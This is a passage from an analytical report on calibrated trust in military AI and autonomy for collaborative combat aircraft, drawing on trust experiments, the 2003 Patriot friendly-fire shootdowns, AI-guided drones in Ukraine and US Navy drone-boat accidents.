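The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets better calibrated, though they say the experiment can't prove it. The cadets may also have been more careful to begin with. The civilians took part in 2022, before many people learned from chatbots that AI can be confidently wrong. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little, but testing civilians again in 2025 would have settled the question.

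The cadets seemed no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion", or rejecting correct advice, in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. These rates look too high. They are based on totals of 516 and 1,592 trials, which are close to the number of all the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice (about 524 and 1,560), so the count apparently includes people who had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about disuse. The finding on wrong advice is more reliable, since the cadets were right more often at first and so had more chances to be misled.

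### What officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from such groups. Each officer read nine scenarios in which US Army forces used a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary, and rated how much they trusted the technology. Lushenko varied nine features of the scenarios at random, a method called a conjoint experiment, which lets a researcher estimate the effect of each feature separately. Average trust was around 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

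| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| From 0–2 civilian deaths to the highest number | −0.31 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From some human control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Air, ground or space; which other countries use it | No clear effect |

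The last row is relevant to the claim that rivalry drives these purchases. Officers did not trust the technology more when China or Russia also had it. Some said they trusted it less, because an adversary who used it might also know how to counter it.

One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" before trusting a strike system with no accountable human. The detector described earlier could nominally meet that standard even if two out of three of its flags were wrong. A more useful measure for military buyers would be the share of flags they can expect to be correct in the airspace where they expect to fight.

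Lushenko presents his results as evidence about advice to national leaders, but the scenarios describe a weapon used by ground forces, so the results are better evidence about trust on the battlefield. They also measure what officers say, and Lushenko (2023) argued in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve weapons they don't trust, so stated trust is a poor guide to what commanders will field. The article also described the Air Force's Loyal Wingman as able to find and attack targets without human oversight, which is not how the Air Force describes its CCAs. If officers share that impression, some of their distrust concerns an aircraft that nobody has announced plans to buy.

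Lushenko and Robert Sparrow also surveyed cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Kahn and colleagues, summarising this line of work, say the respondents trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

There is less public evidence about other countries' forces. Lushenko cites a 2025 study of senior British officers, who weighed much the same factors as the Americans. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he describes research on Australian and South Korean soldiers as more descriptive than experimental, and says it doesn't directly address trust between people and machines. The Chinese, Japanese and Australian participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment were civilians, and the main analysis pooled all nine countries. The experiment therefore can't show whether a Japanese pilot would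 rely on an American CCA as an American pilot would, a question that matters if the allies plan to share software.

### Pilots in jets and simulators

The studies closest to CCA operations put trained pilots in a cockpit. In the programme that led to the X-62A dogfights, DARPA (2023) flew test pilots in L-29s, two-seat jet trainers that the University of Iowa had fitted with sensors. The pilot left the dogfight to an AI agent while working on a battle management task, and the sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses. In one Iowa experiment, nine pilots flew nine live scenarios while researchers tracked their eye movements, mental workload and performance on the second task. A pilot who trusts the software should spend more time on that task and less time checking the software.

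Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes how a contractor combined physical signals such as heart rate with the pilots' use of the controls to build a model of their trust. With this method, pilots don't have to interrupt the fight to answer questions. But the signals don't always reflect trust, since a hard turn also raises the heart rate and a pilot may watch the software closely out of curiosity.

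Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested a situation closer to the planned use of CCAs. They work for CAE, a company that sells military training and paid for the study. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four simulated CCAs from a tablet. In each of four missions, they decided which of five radar signals came from real air defences rather than decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score for each signal, and a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some of the scores wrong. Participants could check the readings from individual aircraft, and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

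On a scale of 1 to 5, average trust was 3.82 in the two missions that started with good recommendations and 2.37 in the two that started with bad ones. Participants followed more recommendations, and identified more signals correctly, when the system was good. But trust was not significantly different between the mission where all five recommendations were right and the one where the first three were right and the last two wrong. The start of a mission seems to have set the level of trust, and two errors were too few to lower it much.

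A CCA that works well on the way to Taiwan but badly once jamming begins would create the same situation. Participants in the simulator found out about each error immediately, but a real pilot might not learn for hours, if ever, whether a target had been a decoy.

PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports a more encouraging simulator result. Experienced fighter pilots monitored four CCAs and chose one to strike a ground target. When one of the four was unreliable, the pilots' trust in the others did not fall significantly. This is what Lee and See meant by specificity, although a small experiment can easily miss a modest fall in trust.

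### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

Both simulator studies gave every participant four CCAs, so neither can show whether two would have been easier or six too many. Scielzo and Lin varied the workload by having some fishing boats turn hostile in half of the missions, which forced participants to steer around them. Higher reported workload was associated with worse performance in only one of the four missions, and Scielzo and Lin thought the extra task might have been too easy.

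Suppose a CCA needs ten seconds of the pilot's attention each minute. A pilot with nothing else to do could direct six. A pilot who spends 60 per cent of the time flying the jet and watching for threats has 24 seconds a minute left, enough for two, which is also the ratio in the Air Force's early plans. These are rough upper limits, because two aircraft may need help at the same moment.

| Attention each CCA needs per minute | Limit for a pilot with 24 seconds to spare |
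|---|---|
| 5 seconds (little checking) | 4 |
| 10 seconds | 2 |
| 20 seconds (repeated orders, careful checking) | 1 |

A pilot can direct more aircraft either because the software needs less attention or because the pilot has stopped checking it, and the two cases look the same to an observer. An air force that assigned each pilot more CCAs without improving the software would encourage misuse, because pilots could keep up only by skipping checks.

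### Ways of building calibrated trust

Some experimental evidence supports training people to work with autonomous teammates. One simulator study tested 30 teams of three operating a remotely piloted aircraft, with a researcher playing an autonomous teammate. Some teams practised passing information at the right moment, some learned about the teammate's shortcomings, and the rest had ordinary training. The researchers then made the equipment and the teammate fail during missions. Teams that had practised communication overcame more of the teammate's failures. Teams that had learned about its shortcomings reported steadier trust but performed no better than those with ordinary training. If that holds for CCAs, rehearsing what to do when the software fails will be more useful than lectures on its limits.

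The evidence on machines' explanations of their output is mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs push users to question and check the output. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A pilot in combat has little time to read explanations.

Showing users a machine's uncertainty has worked in at least one careful test. A presentation to NDIA, a US defence industry association, cites a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which a display of the system's current confidence calibrated trust better than information about its overall reliability. In a simulator, 30 instructor pilots used a decision aid that advised them on ice forming on the aircraft, and those who saw the changing confidence level had fewer stalls. Participants in Scielzo and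 Lin's experiment also saw confidence scores, but did worse when the scores were wrong. A display therefore helps only if the confidence it shows drops when the software is likely to be wrong.

The same presentation describes a plan for dogfights in which one system estimates how much the pilot trusts the autonomy and another estimates how much trust it deserves, based on its record in similar situations. Comparing the two estimates would show whether the pilot was relying on the autonomy too much or too little. The plan is sensible, but there may be no such record for Chinese wartime jamming.

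*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by DARPA, tested a system that guides pilots' attention. Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres in which a simulated autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft while they worked on other tasks. With the system on, their trust and task performance rose and their mental workload fell. The performance gain is the more useful result, because higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the software too little before. The tests took place in actual flight, but the pilots were judging a simulated agent rather than real autonomous software.

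Gradual authority means giving software more tasks as it proves reliable. FAA (2022), a briefing on the US aviation regulator's website, recommends starting with basic assistance features and adding automation in steps, which would check performance and build trust at the same time. The briefing does not test this experimentally. The approach suits CCAs well because a squadron could let the software navigate for months before letting it suggest targets.

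### Simulators and real danger

None of the participants in these experiments risked being shot down. Danger might make a pilot check the software more carefully, or leave no time to check it. The time limits in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment imitate some of that pressure, but participants faced no consequences for a wrong answer. The Iowa flights were the most realistic, with real manoeuvres and some risk of an accident.

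An enemy would also change the machine's errors. The error rates in these studies were set in advance, while Chinese forces would look for whatever fools the software and use it repeatedly. They could also behave predictably for weeks in peacetime so that crews came to trust a system that China already knew how to defeat. None of the experiments described here included an opponent trying to manipulate trust.

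The groups of pilots are also small. To tell an 18 per cent rate of following wrong advice from an 8 per cent rate, researchers need roughly 180 cases of wrong advice in each group. With nine or 14 pilots, each would have to fly many missions, and repeated answers from one person provide less information than answers from different people. Civilians and cadets are much easier to recruit, which is presumably why the largest samples contain no fighter pilots.

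The Pentagon has recognised the measurement problem and in 2023 established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng et al., 2025) describes an Army laboratory's part in the center's work to develop standards for testing calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit could supply better data than any of these surveys if it recorded each time a pilot accepted or overrode a CCA's recommendation, and whether the pilot was right.

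## Combat use and accidents

Soldiers have relied on automated weapons in war for decades, but as of early December 2026 there was no public report of an American, Australian or Chinese CCA in combat. The closest case is a Russian S-70, a large jet drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. A Russian fighter shot it down over eastern Ukraine in October 2024, apparently because its operators had lost control of it. The rest of the combat evidence comes from ground-based missiles, small drones and one-way attack drones.

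### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), it can't fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an early American defence against nuclear missiles. A few mistaken shots would have mattered little in a nuclear war, but nearly every aircraft over Iraq in 2003 was friendly.

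On the night of 22 March, a pair of British Tornado jets was returning to Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence:

1. The second Tornado began descending toward its base. Its flight path now met the criteria in the Patriot's computer for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal.
2. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
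3. The Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. It got no reply.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their rules let them fire in self-defence, and they did. The missile killed both airmen.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw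 little of the wider airspace.

The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the IFF failure. Its investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Early reports, such as Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), suggested that the Tornado's crew had missed a safe-return zone. But the British board found that the Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights, and that planners had written those procedures without allowing for where the Patriots might fire.

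Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that the batteries could stay in automatic mode but no missile could launch until someone had checked again. On 2 April that precaution contributed to the next shootdown. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars or from some other source caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted target, detected a US Navy F/A-18 there and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

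Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in which one battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile and told the command centre, which agreed. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Everyone became more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command said no discipline was warranted, which may mean that the recommendation was not followed.

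The two accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's version deserves weight because he helped lead the Army's later study of Patriot crews, though he published it 14 years after the incident. In Central Command's version, both batteries made the same mistake, so the second battery's report was not a real check.

In a third incident, a crew left their Patriot battery on automatic while they took cover, and its radar identified an American F-16 as hostile, according to Government Executive. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

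### What the inquiries changed

The Patriot's safety record looks much better measured per sortie than per engagement. According to Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But the Patriots made only 11 engagements. Nine were against real ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable, and the other two (18 per cent) killed friendly aircrew. A crew about to fire needs the per-engagement rate, and a military that tracked only the per-sortie rate would see little reason to change anything.

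The panel blamed poor IFF, which exercises had already exposed, and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. It also found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a war with 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control. Government Executive reported that an Army briefing went further and urged units to run the system manually.

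*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the general responsible for Army air defence worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley had warned of this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He thought the Army had drawn the wrong lesson from the 1991 Gulf War, when the automatic mode seemed to work, and had then cut crews' training and experience.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, and the coalition was lucky that Iraq did not fire more of them. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Air Force still held the authority to fire. The Army had added a check to the launch decision process and taught crews to question the software's labels. It had not made training much longer, and soldiers still left the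 job before they were proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests when events did not follow the script.

Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He wanted to keep the automatic mode, since people can't keep up with dozens of incoming missiles and a crew that interferes too much could be overwhelmed. But he wanted crews to learn from hard cases when to rely on it, which is close to what researchers now call calibrated trust.

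### Last-mile guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, software has mostly taken over the final part of a drone's flight, where jamming does the most damage. Russian units protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that reach only 200 to 300 metres, so a remotely steered drone tends to lose its radio link just before impact. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes a widely used remedy called VGI-9. The pilot flies a small first-person-view (FPV) drone using video from its camera. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot locks on to a target, the software steers the rest of the way, with or without a radio link. Because a person picks the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous by the American definition.

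Software also identifies vehicles in video and navigates without satellite signals. To navigate, the drone compares the roads and rivers below it with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), which cites the defence ministry.

Early results were poor. In January 2024 a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle but veered away at the last moment, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). The institute reported that both sides struggled with lock-on software into early 2025 and turned instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range FPV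 drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

The American-developed Hornet, one of the longer-range drones, can fly more than 200 kilometres. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, describes drones of this kind as homing in on targets semi-autonomously, while Janes describes an optical system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. The difference matters because an operator can't watch a target before the drone reaches it. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said the operator can guide a drone to an area, where it searches for the target itself if the link fails. Under the US directive, a drone that picks its own target this way would be an autonomous weapon. The expert thought operators would remain necessary, since an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

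In 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian forces kept humans in charge of the decision to attack and that no fully autonomous system was in use. That may no longer be quite true of the longer-range drones.

### How much the software helps

The most quoted estimate, from CSIS, is that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At 15 per cent, a unit needs nearly seven drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs fewer than two. The estimate rests on interviews with officers and manufacturers, and nobody matched the two groups of drones for targets, weather or jamming. CSIS also reported that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 per cent of their targets without the software, so the improvement over them is between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Much of the benefit may come from letting average pilots perform like good ones. A hit here means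 landing within a "reasonable" distance of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

Official figures have a different weakness in that they leave out misses. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results* counts confirmed hits, and the official claim in Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* measures how often Ukraine uses the software.

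| Figure | Who gave it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 819,737 drone strikes confirmed on video in 2025 | Official: Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | Misses; which drones had AI guidance |
| AI-guided strikes up tenfold in 2026 | Official: the ministry and its technology accelerator, Defense Daily | Misses |
| 130 mid-range strikes on logistics vehicles in May 2026 | Outside analysts, RSIS | Strikes that left no public evidence; misses |
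| More than 10,000 Hornets used in three months, most with AI guidance | Unnamed defence source, Janes | Hits |
| Hit rate up from 10–20% to 70–80% | Research interviews, CSIS | A matched comparison |
| VGI-9 strikes targets moving at up to 80 km/h | Manufacturers, CSIS | An independent test |
| ZIR guidance kit locks on from 1 km, accurate to about 90 cm | Manufacturer, CSIS | An independent test |

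The 130 strikes and the 10,000 Hornets cover different months and different targets, so dividing one by the other does not give a reliable success rate. The ministry's trials can produce one, because every drone gets the same task and misses are counted. According to Defense Daily, each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it.

### LUCAS and the war with Iran

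American forces first used the LUCAS one-way attack drone in combat on 28 February 2026, at the start of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran. They fired it alongside Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026), and Iran responded with Shaheds aimed at the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain. LUCAS is nearly a copy of the Shahed. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Uses Shahed-Class Strike Drone in First Combat Deployment* traces it to a target drone that an Arizona company made for US forces to practise shooting down Shaheds.

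Each LUCAS drone costs about $35,000, according to Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon could buy 700 to 850 of them for the price of one CCA. If LUCAS flies to preset coordinates, as the Shahed does, its use provides no evidence about whether pilots can work with uncrewed aircraft.

Central Command confirmed in a statement quoted by Task & Purpose that the drones took part in the first hours of the operation, but it did not say what they hit. Hit rates can vary widely, as they have for Russia's Shaheds. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* put their hit rate as low as 5 per cent in some large or deep attacks and as high as 66 per cent on one day in August 2025. Those rates count every drone launched, including those without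 warheads.

Larger drones have done badly against air defences too. In the spring of 2025, US officials acknowledged losing seven MQ-9 Reapers to Houthi forces in Yemen in under six weeks, at a cost of more than $200 million. That is nearly $30 million each, about what the Air Force expects to pay for a CCA. A CCA is much faster and harder to see on radar than a Reaper, but Chinese air defences are far stronger than the Houthis'.

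*Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, calls the loss of three American F-15E fighters to friendly fire in March 2026 a precise recurrence of the 2003 Patriot failures. The resemblance is worth investigating, but the blog is a weak source. An inquiry would first need to establish which weapon fired, in what mode, and what its crew saw.

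The Pentagon has acted most visibly on the lesson that speed matters. Central Command set up its LUCAS squadron four months after Hegseth ordered faster purchases of cheap drones, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025), and the squadron was in combat less than three months later. Hegseth's September order on drone defences, which told commanders to count delay as a risk, follows the same thinking. LUCAS is a good argument for buying simple weapons quickly, but a weaker one for hurrying a CCA, which has to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and return from its mission.

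### Drone boats off California

Two accidents in US Navy tests in 2025 involved the kind of software arrangement the Air Force has chosen for its CCAs. In July, an autonomous boat stalled off the California coast. While officials tried to fix the software, a second autonomous boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to The Independent. Video of the collision (*New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California*, The Maritime Executive, 2025) shows the first boat drifting and the second approaching at high speed. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea the other.

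Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

According to a Reuters report carried by Taiwan News, a person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, so this explanation depends on one anonymous source.

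If that source is right, the problem arose at the interface between one company's software and another's vehicle, which A-GRA is meant to standardise for CCAs. The towing accident happened with people close to the machine, as ground crews will be when they refuel and reload CCAs on small airfields. Navy officials had also told GAO that unclear responsibilities among the offices working on autonomous systems caused confusion, though GAO did not link this to the accidents.

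### What carries over to the western Pacific

The most useful idea from Ukraine is to have a person choose the target before the jamming starts and let software finish the attack, which fits the semi-autonomous rules for CCAs well. But Ukrainian software typically locks on from about a kilometre away, a distance two jets flying head-on would cover in about two seconds. A CCA has to choose its target from tens of kilometres away, using radar or heat sensors.

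At that distance the pilot sees a symbol on a display, as the Patriot crews did, rather than a truck on a video feed. This may explain why CSIS reported that Ukrainian soldiers learn to use guided drones in half an hour to a day, while Hawley argued that automation often demands more training. An FPV pilot can see what the software has locked on to, but a pilot who can't see the target has to know when the software is likely to be wrong, which takes much longer to learn.

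Distance also limits which Ukrainian weapons would be useful. A Hornet could cross the Taiwan Strait, so Taiwan could use it against an invasion fleet, but one launched from Okinawa would fall far short of Taiwan. Longer range requires more fuel and a larger, more expensive aircraft. Losing three aircraft out of ten costs about $105,000 for LUCAS drones and $75 million to $90 million for CCAs. Ukraine's engineers can also retrain their software on thousands of recent attacks, while the US Air Force has no combat recordings of the Chinese jammers it expects to face.

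The Patriot cases may be more relevant than anything from Ukraine, because a war over Taiwan would again put many friendly aircraft, from several countries, near automated air defences. Small detachments would arrive at remote airfields with some of their equipment still in transit, as happened with the battery that shot down the Tornado. More uncrewed aircraft would also mean more IFF traffic. According to the Army briefing on Iraq, aircraft transponders had jammed in earlier tests because too many systems were querying them at once.

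A CCA could also be the victim of friendly fire. If its IFF failed on the way back to Okinawa, no pilot aboard could answer a radio call or turn away. The Tornado's crew did not know their IFF was faulty, so the commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that cockpit warnings cover every kind of IFF failure. A CCA's software could run that check throughout the flight and alert the pilot directing it to any failure before the aircraft came within range of friendly missiles.
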